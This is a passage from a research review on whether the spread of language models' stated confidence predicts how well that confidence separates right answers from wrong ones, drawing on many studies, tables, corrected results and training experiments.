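A mechanism that raises every confidence equally harms discrimination only when confidences reach the top of the scale and become ties, so weakening it may improve only calibration. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the effect of the components they had found, Qwen's calibration error on NQOpen, a set of questions from Google searches, fell from 0.551 to 0.103, and its Brier score improved from 0.485 to 0.159. But Qwen got about 21% of these questions right, so giving every answer a confidence of 21% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.165. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore possible without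 distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Llama's Brier score improved to 0.199, which is still worse than a constant confidence would achieve. The researchers did not report AUROCs.

Kumaran looked for the commitment signal inside Gemma 4 31B. A simple classifier predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later commit to its answer. It used the network's internal activity immediately after the model had answered, before any mention of abstaining. A classifier of the same kind predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the two relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity.

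Kumaran then changed the model's internal activity directly, using a pattern linked to stated confidence but not to answer probability. Pushing it towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, which is evidence that this internal state affects the decision. The experiment doesn't show that the stated number itself affects the decision, and Kumaran doesn't claim it does. The classifier's AUROC of 0.66 for correctness was about the same as that of the model's stated confidence and answer probabilities combined. It therefore found little extra information about correctness that a better way of asking for confidence might bring out.

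## What comparisons of models show about spread and discrimination

A wide spread of stated confidence doesn't mathematically guarantee good discrimination, but models with a wide spread might still tend to discriminate well in practice. Testing this requires the standard deviation of stated confidence and a measure of discrimination for many models, and few studies publish both. Most report the share of answers given at maximum confidence, the number of distinct confidence values or the mean confidence instead of the standard deviation.

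### Models that hardly vary their confidence

Models whose stated confidence barely varies tend to discriminate poorly. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of a model's confidence numbers were 95 or higher, with a range of 72.4% to 96.8% across models. The AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B.

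Two of these models must have varied their confidence at or above 50, although the paper describes it as "a constant" because neither went below 50 in more than 500 answers. A constant gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the lowest AUROC among the seven models was 0.527.

Even these saturated numbers contained some information about difficulty. When Cacioli averaged the seven models' confidence on each question, the average had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the models have information that is lost when they state a number, though some of it evidently remains, since the average comes from the stated numbers. An operator who runs only one model can't compute that average.

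Cacioli also asked the models to express their confidence by choosing one of ten phrases instead of giving a number. The share of ratings at the ceiling fell almost to zero for most models, but five of the seven then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. Cacioli told them to classify their confidence in "the answer above", but the instruction, as quoted in the paper, didn't include a request for an answer. The test therefore can't show whether ratings less concentrated at the ceiling would have better separated right answers from wrong ones.

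Google's Gemma 3 1B is even more extreme. In the 33-model study, it stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of questions, and its AUROC was 0.498. Only 38.8% of its answers were right, so by the limit derived earlier for saturated models, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.53, even if it had stated confidence below 100 only on wrong answers.

Yet Gemma 3 12B had the smallest SD of the 33 models, which Cacioli gives as 3.3. Gemma 3 1B's SD was larger, so the remaining 4% of its numbers must be well below 100 (about 83 or lower, if they were all the same). The 12B model's AUROC was 0.505, close to the 0.509 that Shen measured for the same model on science questions. So the 1B model ranks above the 12B model by SD, although neither can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

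Older models show the same pattern. Cacioli reanalysed 112,909 answers that Yang and colleagues had collected from 11 models on ten question sets with their simplest prompt. The SD of Qwen1.5-7B's stated confidence averaged 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model never used more than six different values on a question set. Its AUROC averaged 0.501 and never exceeded 0.508. Gemma 1.1 7B stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on at least 97% of its errors in every set, and its AUROC averaged 0.520.

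Across 110 combinations of model and question set, AUROC averaged 0.607 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.89. The reanalysis does not report the correlation between SD and AUROC over those combinations. That correlation would test the proxy much better than a comparison of two extreme models.

A saturated model can also be closely related to one that isn't. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) compared MedGemma, a Google model trained further on medical data, with Gemma 3 27B, the general model it was built from. Both had to name the tissue type in 10,004 small images of bowel tissue and in another 7,180 from different patients.

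MedGemma gave the same confidence value to 96% of the images. Its AUROC was 0.499 on the first set and 0.528 on the second. Gemma 3 used nine confidence values and had an AUROC of 0.70. Because 96% of its answers were tied, MedGemma could not have scored above about 0.56 on the first set, whatever confidence it stated for the rest.

This changed with the prompt. Under one restructured prompt, MedGemma's confidence was about as useful as Gemma 3's for deciding which images to send to a specialist. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen their main prompt for classification performance alone, before looking at confidence. An AUROC of 0.70 is also not typical of Gemma 3 27B, which scored only 0.57 on the MMLU questions in the 33-model study.

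Some reports of constant confidence are based on weaker evidence. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the mean confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under 19 kinds and degrees of image damage, even when low light cut its accuracy to 22%. Its AUROC was close to chance in most conditions. The paper calls the confidence "effectively a constant", but a steady mean does not show that the individual values were alike. A model that alternated between 0.78 and 0.98 would also average 0.88.

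A high ceiling share does not always mean poor discrimination either. The median model in the 33-model study stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of its answers, so at least 17 models had a ceiling share that high. Only 14 models had an AUROC below 0.7 after the correction described below, so at least three models with a ceiling share of 91% or more had an AUROC of 0.7 or higher.

### Six models that vary their confidence more

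Dai and Wang report several measures of spread and the AUROC for six models. The figures are averages over general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, with confidence on the usual 0 to 100 scale. The bottom row gives each column's rank correlation with the AUROC, calculated from their tables.

| Model | AUROC | Central 90% range (points) | Entropy (bits) | Distinct values | Accuracy |
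|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 12.4 | 1.42 | 21 | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.84 | 10.5 | 1.88 | 28 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.82 | 9.1 | 1.12 | 19 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 9.2 | 1.71 | 24 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 6.9 | 0.95 | 17 | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.74 | 7.8 | 1.01 | 15 | 68% |
| Rank correlation with AUROC | | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

All three measures of spread rise with the AUROC, and the central range ranks the six models in almost the same order as the AUROC does. This is the best evidence for using spread as a proxy for discrimination.

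Six models are weak evidence, though. If spread and AUROC were unrelated, chance would produce a rank correlation at least as far from zero as 0.89 about 3% of the time, and one at least as far as 0.66 about 17% of the time. Even the 3% is too low, because the 0.89 comes from the best of three measures. The models also aren't independent, since two are from the Llama 4 family and two from Qwen3.

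Accuracy may also explain the differences in AUROC. Its rank correlation with AUROC is 0.71, the same as for the number of distinct confidence values and higher than for entropy. More capable models may be better both at answering questions and at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and six models are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of spread.

The entropy figures also look wrong. Dai and Wang report that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68.4% of questions and that its three most common values covered 92.1%. Sorting its answers into three groups (100, the next two values, and everything else) gives an entropy of 1.16 bits. Separating the values within those groups cannot lower the entropy, yet the table gives 0.95. The figures for three of the other models are also too low. Using natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones would explain much of the discrepancy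 and would not change the ranking, but the 0.66 deserves less weight than the 0.89.

GPT-5.2 had the highest AUROC in the table, 0.88, even though nine tenths of its confidence numbers fell within a range of about 12 points. An evaluator who expected useful confidence to spread from 40 to 100 would have rejected it.

Dai and Wang noticed that models with low entropy tended to score worse on their version of the M-ratio. They then changed the confidence scale, which is a more direct test than comparing models that differ in many other ways.

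### A larger set of older models

A larger comparison suggests the opposite. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) gave 48 models of the GPT-4 era and earlier 300 questions in the style of a specialist medical exam and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They do not report SDs, but they give a 95% confidence interval for the mean confidence of 43 models. Such an interval normally extends 1.96 × SD / √n on either side of the mean, where n is the number of answers, so for the same n, a wider interval means a larger SD.

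Grouping the 43 models by the width of that interval gives:

| Width of the interval | Models | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 10 | 0.551 |
| 0.16 to 0.25 | 22 | 0.556 |
| 0.26 to 0.74 | 11 | 0.526 |

The models with the widest intervals discriminated slightly worse than the other models. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest AUROC, 0.626, and the SD of its stated confidence was at most about 0.7 on the ten-point scale. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest AUROC, 0.455, and its SD was about 1.5 if nearly all of its 300 answers counted.

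The width of the interval is only a rough substitute for the SD, because the number of answers with a stated confidence varied between models. Some models left out their confidence, and others hit the length limit before stating it. A compressed version of Llama 3 8B has the widest interval. With 300 answers, its SD would be about 3.3, almost the largest possible for its mean of 8.65, so it probably stated its confidence in far fewer. Dropping the three widest intervals still leaves that group's mean AUROC at 0.53.

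Two other features of the study may have weakened any link. The researchers ran the models at temperature 1, so part of the spread is random variation that would change if they asked again. The AUROCs were also all between 0.455 and 0.626, so the models differed little in discrimination. Still, using spread to choose among these models would not have helped, and might have led someone to pick one of the small Llama models that were hardly better than guessing.

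### The case of GPT-oss-120B

The most striking evidence against using spread as a proxy for discrimination used to come from a single model. In the first version of the 33-model study, Cacioli reported that GPT-oss-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, had the widest spread of all (SD 21.3) but an AUROC of only 0.530. It got 89.7% of the questions right.

Cacioli presented GPT-oss-120B's result as a distinct kind of failure, the opposite of saturation. A saturated model's confidence doesn't vary, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas GPT-oss-120B's confidence seemed to vary widely without separating them. Cacioli described it as a model that "expresses uncertainty but does not know when it should". The smaller GPT-oss-20B had less spread but discriminated better, with an SD of only 8.2 and an AUROC of 0.793.

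The first version also claimed that the large model was worse than chance on natural science, where its AUROC was 0.436. Its own figures didn't support that, because the 95% interval (0.326 to 0.540) included 0.5.

The second version withdrew the result. The evaluation software had failed to find a confidence number in 980 of the model's 1,500 responses and filled in 50 each time. In a related paper, Cacioli adds that the log contains no case where GPT-oss-120B itself stated 50. The share of filled-in values ranged from 59% to 74% across the six subject areas. The AUROC was 0.800 on the 518 answers with both a readable choice and a confidence number from the model.

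The error is enough to produce both of the original figures. Start with the SD. About 65.3% of the values were 50, and the other 34.7% came from the model. If those averaged about 95 and varied little, the SD of the mixture is

√(0.653 × 0.347) × (95 − 50) = 21.4,

which is almost exactly the published 21.3. On this reading, nearly all the spread was the distance between the software's number and the model's numbers.

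For the AUROC, the important fact is that the defaults landed on right and wrong answers almost evenly. Accuracy was 90.0% where the software supplied the number and 89.6% where the model did. That makes 882 right and 98 wrong answers with a default, and 464 right and 54 wrong answers with a real confidence number. If all the real numbers were above 50, the pairs of right and wrong answers score as follows:

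| Confidence in right answer | Confidence in wrong answer | Number of pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Default | 464 × 98 = 45,472 | 45,472 |
| Default | Default | 882 × 98 = 86,436 | 43,218 |
| Real | Real | 464 × 54 = 25,056 | 20,045 |
| Default | Real | 882 × 54 = 47,628 | 0 |
| | | 204,592 | 108,735 |

The AUROC is 108,735 / 204,592 = 0.53, as first published. Only the pairs in which the model stated both confidences measure its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Those pairs alone give an AUROC of 0.80, but they make up only an eighth of the total. The results for the other pairs depended on 50s filled in by the software, which were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

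The corrected AUROC of 0.800 is also uncertain, by roughly 0.07 either way, because it rests on 54 errors. More importantly, the 518 answers are not a random sample. The model gave a readable number in only about a third of its responses, and the reason it did so in some responses and not others could be related to how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was similar with and without a readable number, which suggests that the missing answers weren't much harder, but doesn't show what confidence the model would have stated for them. In the saturation study, readable confidence numbers were missing more often for right answers (18.8%) than for wrong ones (10.1%).

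The correction changes other conclusions too. The first version argued that, among OpenAI's models, how a model was trained mattered more than its size, partly because the 20B model did much better than the 120B one. Their corrected AUROCs are nearly equal, at 0.793 and 0.800. The 20B model still outperforms the much newer GPT-5.4, which scored 0.649.

Another of Cacioli's studies went wrong in a similar way. Models had to decide whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and whether to bet on it. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions. The software recorded these as answers that the model kept and bet on, then scored them as errors. This made R1 appear more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. On the remaining questions, it withdrew 95% of its right answers but made only six errors, too few to tell whether its withdrawals were related to correctness.

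### Looking for a replacement

The imaginary coin-flipping model already proves that spread is not sufficient for discrimination, so that claim doesn't depend on GPT-oss-120B. The retraction does matter for whether capable models behave this way on ordinary questions.

No published case fully demonstrates wide spread without discrimination. Almost none of GPT-5.6 Sol's spread in Lee's test reflected correctness, but Lee had picked the texts to be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite comes closer. Its confidence on *Confidence Bench* fell into two clusters with almost the same accuracy, but a quarter of those questions had answers no model could know. On the MMLU questions in the 33-model study, the same model had an AUROC of 0.66.

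Llama 3.2 1B in the gastroenterology test is the nearest match on standard exam questions. Its confidence had an SD of 1.5 on a ten-point scale, or 15 points out of 100, and its AUROC was 0.455. With about 90 right answers and 200 wrong ones, chance could produce an AUROC that far below 0.5, so the model probably had no discrimination rather than reversed confidence. However, the SD is estimated from the width of an interval, and some of the spread must come from sampling at temperature 1. The model is also very small and got only 31% of the questions right.

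Some models have a fairly wide spread and little or no discrimination, but each example has a weakness that GPT-oss-120B seemed not to have. Too few studies report both an SD and an AUROC to conclude that this combination is rare. The 33-model study doesn't list each model's SD, but its answers are public, so anyone could remove the default values, calculate the SDs and correlate them with the AUROCs.

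### Better doubt or fewer errors

Comparing successive generations of a model removes some of the differences between developers. The AUROCs in the 33-model study are steady enough for this comparison. Cacioli found a correlation of 0.88 between the AUROCs from two samples of MMLU questions for the 20 models that answered both.

Two of the improvements in AUROC were large. It rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5, and from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 stayed close to 0.80.

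In the revised version of the study, Cacioli traces these gains to different causes. Opus 4.5 improved because it more reliably gave lower confidence to its wrong answers, while Gemma 4 improved by correctly answering questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong.

It may seem odd that removing errors can improve discrimination. Take an imaginary model that answers 1,000 questions and states either 95 or 60. Its successor could improve in either way:

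| | Right, stated 95 | Wrong, stated 95 | Wrong, stated 60 | SD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 700 | 270 | 30 | 6.0 | 0.55 |
| Successor with fewer errors | 940 | 30 | 30 | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| Successor with better doubt | 700 | 150 | 150 | 12.5 | 0.75 |

The successor with fewer errors states the same confidence as the old model on every question, so its SD is the same. The only difference is that it correctly answers 240 questions that the old model got wrong at a confidence of 95. The 30 errors with low confidence are now half of all its errors instead of a tenth, so its AUROC is 0.20 higher than the old model's. The successor with better doubt has the same AUROC as the one with fewer errors, but its SD is twice the old model's.

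An evaluator who looked only at the SD would see the improvement in one successor and miss it in the other. With real models the comparison is less clean, because answers and confidence both change from one generation to the next. Gemma 4 31B is also slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B, and Google may have changed much else in its training.

The first version of the study treated the jump from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 as its clearest evidence that training can greatly improve how well a model monitors its own answers. But if the gain came mostly from eliminating errors, Gemma 4 may be little better than Gemma 3 at recognising its mistakes. Its confidence is still more useful on these questions, because fewer of its remaining errors have high stated confidence. On harder questions, where confident errors could become common again, much of that advantage might disappear.

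## What happens to discrimination when spread is changed on purpose

Changing how one model states its confidence, and measuring the effect on its spread and discrimination, is a more direct test than comparing different models.

### A different confidence scale

Dai and Wang gave models the same questions with different confidence scales, and told them each time that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. They converted each number to its position on the scale, so 19 on a 0–20 scale and 95 on a 0–100 scale both count as 0.95. They measured discrimination with their own version of the M-ratio. As explained earlier, its meta-d′ is really a type 2 d′, which compares only how many right and wrong answers lie above a single cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95.

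The 0–20 scale did best. All seven models had a higher M-ratio on it than on the 0–100 scale (0.82 on average, against 0.76), while their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Entropy also rose in the two models for which the paper gives it on both scales. But two other changes raised entropy as well:

| Change | GPT-5.2 entropy (bits) | GPT-5.2 M-ratio | Llama 4 Maverick entropy (bits) | Llama 4 Maverick M-ratio |
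|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 scale instead of 0–100 | 1.48 → 2.85 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 1.95 → 3.02 | 0.84 → 0.91 |
| Temperature 1 instead of 0 | 1.48 → 1.72 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 1.95 → 2.24 | 0.84 → 0.81 |
| 3–38 scale instead of 0–100 | 1.42 → 1.76 | 0.92 → 0.72 | 1.88 → 2.08 | 0.82 → 0.64 |

The first two rows are for MMLU and the third is an average over three test sets. Only the 0–20 scale raised the M-ratio. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of number more random, which adds variety unrelated to correctness. On the 3–38 scale, entropy rose and the M-ratio fell in all six models tested on it. Between 9% and 21% of the numbers they gave were well outside the permitted range, which may explain some of the extra variety.

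Even on the 0–20 scale, a larger rise in entropy didn't always come with a larger gain in M-ratio. GPT-5.2's entropy rose more than Llama 4 Maverick's, but its M-ratio rose less.

Dai and Wang suggest that the 0–20 scale helps because it has fewer of the round numbers that models tend to give. On MMLU, 94% of GPT-5.2's confidence numbers were multiples of five on the 0–100 scale, compared with 61% on the 0–20 scale. This comparison is misleading because 19 out of 20 means the same as 95 out of 100 but isn't a multiple of five. The share of multiples of five could therefore fall even if the model stated the same levels of confidence on both scales.

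On a scale from 7 to 79, GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 74.5% of the time, though only 19% of the available numbers are multiples of five. Its M-ratio on that scale was 0.85, down from 0.92.

The fixed cut-off makes some of these comparisons unreliable. The M-ratio was 0.02 lower on a 0–97 scale than on the 0–100 scale in every model, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor. But a stated 90 converts to 0.93 on the 0–97 scale, which is above the 0.9 cut-off and counts as high, while on the 0–100 scale it is not above the cut-off. The M-ratio could therefore change even if the model stated the same numbers on both scales. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 mostly avoids this problem, since 19 and 95 both convert to 0.95.

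### Raising the bottom of the scale

Dai and Wang also kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom. The table gives the central 90% range of each model's confidence as a share of the available scale:

| Model | Share used: 0–100 | 20–100 | 60–100 | M-ratio: 0–100 | 20–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.4% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.9% | 8.6% | 4.8% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
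| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.5% | 11.8% | 5.6% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2% | 10.1% | 4.9% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.8% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

With a scale from 20 to 100, four of the six models used a larger share of the scale, but only Gemini's M-ratio rose. None of the changes in M-ratio was statistically significant. A larger share of this shorter scale can also be fewer points. GPT-5.2 used 14.1% of the 80-point scale, or 11.3 points, compared with 12.4 points on the full scale.

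With a scale from 60 to 100, both measures fell in every model. Squeezing the spread may have harmed discrimination, since models that cluster near the top of a shorter scale will produce more ties, but the cut-off could again be responsible for part of the drop. Suppose a model states 95 on some answers and 85 on others, on either scale. On the 0–100 scale, a cut-off of 0.9 separates the two groups. On the 60–100 scale, 95 converts to 0.875, so every answer counts as low and the type 2 d′ can't distinguish the groups. The AUROC would be the same on both scales, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. It would therefore have been a better measure for this experiment, but Dai and Wang report it only for the standard scale.

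### A different prompt

A prompt can widen the spread of a model's stated confidence just by including examples with widely spread confidences. Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts. The most elaborate asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, listed possible sources of uncertainty, and gave five examples with confidences from 0.08 to 0.89, chosen to cover most of the scale. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often copied these numbers, so the researchers discarded every response whose confidence matched one of the examples.

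This prompt improved what Yang and colleagues call reliability the most among larger models. Among smaller models, elaborate prompts reduced reliability, and the best change was to ask for a "probability" instead of a "confidence score". But their definition of reliability includes the variance of the scores and the number of distinct values, so a prompt that only spread the scores out would count as a partial success. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that does depend on correctness, rose only marginally with the elaborate prompt. The prompt did visibly separate GPT-4o's confidence on right answers from its confidence on wrong ones.

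Rewording a prompt can also raise or lower discrimination. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words. This moved the confidence of between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. A paraphrase raised a DeepSeek model's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, but two alternative wordings lowered a Claude Sonnet model's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

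Asking a model to think harder about its confidence doesn't reliably improve discrimination either. Del and colleagues tried this with three open reasoning models. On mathematics, the average AUROC was 0.732 when they simply asked for a confidence number, 0.708 when they asked the model to check its reasoning first, and 0.694 when they asked it to reflect on its certainty. On humanities questions, asking the model to reflect did better than the plain request, at 0.714 compared with 0.700.

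Changing the format can remove saturation without producing useful results, as with the ten-phrase scale in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. Gemma 2 9B got one of 523 questions right, so there was almost nothing to compare its errors with. Llama 3.1 8B still got 65% right, but only 31% of its responses were readable.

### Training with and without examples of doubt

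In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train saturation out of Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli then trained it to give an answer with a confidence based on how many of the ten attempts were right, from 5 for none to 95 for all ten.

Cacioli had registered the plan in advance, including a rule to keep only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct. The rule was meant to avoid training the model on wrong answers, but it also removed nearly all the low confidence targets. After this training failed, Cacioli tried again with all 2,000 questions. Tests on 1,000 new trivia questions gave these results:

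| Version of the model | Answers at 95 or above | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.7% | 57.2% | 0.554 |
| Trained on the 1,107 filtered questions | 98.4% | 49.6% | 0.509 |
| Trained on all 2,000 questions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 0.774 |

The last version's stated confidence was either 5 or 95 on nearly every question, in about equal numbers, so its SD was about 45 out of a possible 50. Of the answers at 95, 77% were right, compared with 22% of those at 5.

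Here a large increase in spread came with much better discrimination. To test whether the model had learned anything about correctness, Cacioli trained another copy on the same confidence targets after shuffling them among the questions. The shuffled targets had exactly the same spread, with an SD of more than 40 points, but the resulting AUROC was 0.501, which is about chance. So the improvement depended on matching low targets to questions the model got wrong.

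The paper describes the targets as a measure of how consistent the model's answers are, but they count correct answers, which requires an answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, it would be perfectly consistent, but its target would be 5. The paper's "self-consistency" signal had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions because scoring it is close to comparing the answer key with itself.

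The successful version is one training run of one small model, and Cacioli devised it after the first version failed. The model's accuracy also fell by 7.5 percentage points, so some of the improvement may come from the model giving different answers. The lower accuracy can't explain all of the improvement, since accuracy fell just as much in the failed version.

On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Reported accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, which is hard to believe after training on trivia. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format that required different software to read, so the results from before and after training may not be comparable.

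### Training that leaves accuracy alone

Steyvers and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They trained GPT-4.1-mini on its own most common answers, with confidence targets based on how often its ten samples agreed. After training, the model used a wider range of confidence numbers, and its accuracy hardly changed. Its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.53 to 0.76 on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on trivia.

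The gains were smaller on subjects outside the training data. Training on all three sets together raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones. Llama 3.1 70B also improved.

Adding random noise to the targets produced many more distinct values but did not improve the AUROC. A separate step converted each agreement score into the actual accuracy at that level of agreement, so a score of 0.9 might become a target of 0.6. This cut calibration error by 0.27 on average but changed the AUROC by only −0.01, which is within the margin of error. The improvement in discrimination therefore came from learning which questions produce consistent answers, not from the exact numbers used as targets.

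To improve discrimination, the training also had to involve stating a confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues instead trained the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, its stated confidence on single questions separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used a training method called ESMA. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answered trivia questions and, in separate conversations, said yes or no when asked whether it knew the answer. A copy earned two points for a right answer with a yes, one point for a no (whether its answer was right or wrong), and nothing for a wrong answer with a yes. They then shifted the model's weights towards those of the best copies and repeated the process.

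Park and colleagues measured graded confidence as the model's probability of saying yes divided by its total probability of saying yes or no. This isn't a stated number, but it shows the same kind of change. In three Qwen2.5 models, confidence moved towards 1 on right answers and towards 0 on wrong ones, and the AUROC reached about 0.75, up from 0.601 for the 3B model.

The yes/no answers themselves tell a less simple story about spread. Counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, the published rates imply the following SDs and AUROCs:

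| Model | SD | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 43% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.54 → 0.70 | 36% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 50% → 61% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 47% → 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 → 0.49 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 54% → 56% |

All five models discriminated better after training, but the SD fell slightly in two of them. Qwen2.5 1.5B is the clearest case because its accuracy also hardly changed. Before training, it already output "yes" about half the time, almost regardless of whether it could answer the question correctly, and training changed which questions got a "yes".

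Park and colleagues tested whether this ability extends to new knowledge. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events, then applied ESMA with ordinary trivia. On questions about the fictional events, the type 2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model uses its own knowledge. However, its yes/no answers matched its actual performance only 48.97% of the time, and it got 48.91% of the questions wrong. If those figures and the d′ come from the same questions, the model must have answered no to almost all of them, and the higher d′ is based on only a few yes answers.

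### Several samples instead of one

Averaging a model's confidence over several samples can improve discrimination while reducing the SD. For example, if the model's average confidence varies across questions with an SD of 5 points, and each report also contains random noise with an SD of 5 points, single reports have an SD of √(25 + 25) = 7.1 across questions. Averaging eight reports per question reduces this to √(25 + 25/8) = 5.3, because most of the noise cancels out. If the differences in average confidence are related to correctness, the AUROC will usually rise. The number of distinct values will also tend to rise, as it did for Qwen3-32B, so this measure of spread can increase while the SD falls.

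Del and colleagues tested averaging on 17 sets of questions with three open reasoning models: GPT-oss-20B, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They took the most common answer and averaged the confidence from the samples that gave it. They also calculated agreement, the share of samples that gave that answer, and a combined score that was the simple average of the two. The average AUROCs were:

| Confidence signal | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
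|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two samples was better than either signal alone from eight samples. A model that always states 95 illustrates why. Its stated confidence has no spread and an AUROC of 0.5. If its two answers agree, the combined score is (95 + 100) / 2 = 97.5, and if they differ, it is (95 + 50) / 2 = 72.5. The new spread comes entirely from whether the answers agree, so how much it helps depends on how closely agreement is related to correctness.

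When the two samples give different answers, the method picks one at random, so on average it is right exactly as often as a single sample. The gain from two samples therefore isn't due to better answers. With eight samples, the most common answer may be more accurate than a single one, which makes the AUROCs harder to compare. The mathematics averages are less certain than the others because one of the three sets has only 60 problems.

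Del and colleagues found that stated confidence and agreement were only weakly correlated when there were few samples, and that combining them helped most where the correlation was lowest. The exact weighting of the two made little difference.

Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, three extra samples all supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement alone had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, well below those of stated confidence. Blending the two raised DeepSeek's AUROC and worsened most measures for Sonnet, but no change was clearly different from zero. Stated confidence was already very good in that study, so agreement had little to add.

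The digit-averaging method of Merdjanovska and colleagues, described earlier, takes less compute because it needs no extra samples. For example, if a model writes 95 but had a 30% chance of starting with an 8 instead of a 9, the score becomes 92. The method produced many more distinct scores but hardly raised the AUROC.

### Which changes added information

Rescaling a model's stated confidence or adding random noise to it can't make it more informative about correctness. Improvement requires new evidence, such as extra samples, which help because a model often gives different answers to questions it can't reliably answer. Steyvers and colleagues trained models to reflect that evidence in a single response, and Cacioli used graded answers for the same purpose.

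The model probably already had some information about which of its answers were right. Before Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to predict whether its answers were right with an AUROC of up to 0.837, while the AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.554. A better scale or prompt could in principle bring out some of that information too. The 0–20 scale is the most promising candidate, but its advantage still needs to be confirmed with AUROCs. Raising the temperature and adding noise to the training targets made stated confidence more varied without improving discrimination.

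## Whether spread is a useful signal for monitoring a deployed model

The operator of a deployed model often has thousands of stated confidence scores but almost no graded answers. The standard deviation of those scores might help the operator notice when they can't be used to filter out wrong answers, choose between models, or detect changes since last month.

### Noticing confidence that cannot filter answers

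A confidence filter works only if the model's stated confidence sometimes falls below the cutoff. If a system withholds answers with confidence below 50 and the model never states less than 60, the filter withholds nothing. The operator can see this in the logs without knowing the right answers.

The overall SD may not show whether the spread is useful at the cut point in use. Confidence numbers spread evenly from 60 to 100 have an SD of about 12, but a cut point of 50 can't separate them because they are all above it. The share of answers below the cut point is a better measure to monitor.

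As with saturation, the share of answers below the cut point limits how many errors the filter can catch. If a model with 80% accuracy puts only 10 of 1,000 answers below the cut point, at least 190 of its 200 errors (95%) pass the filter.

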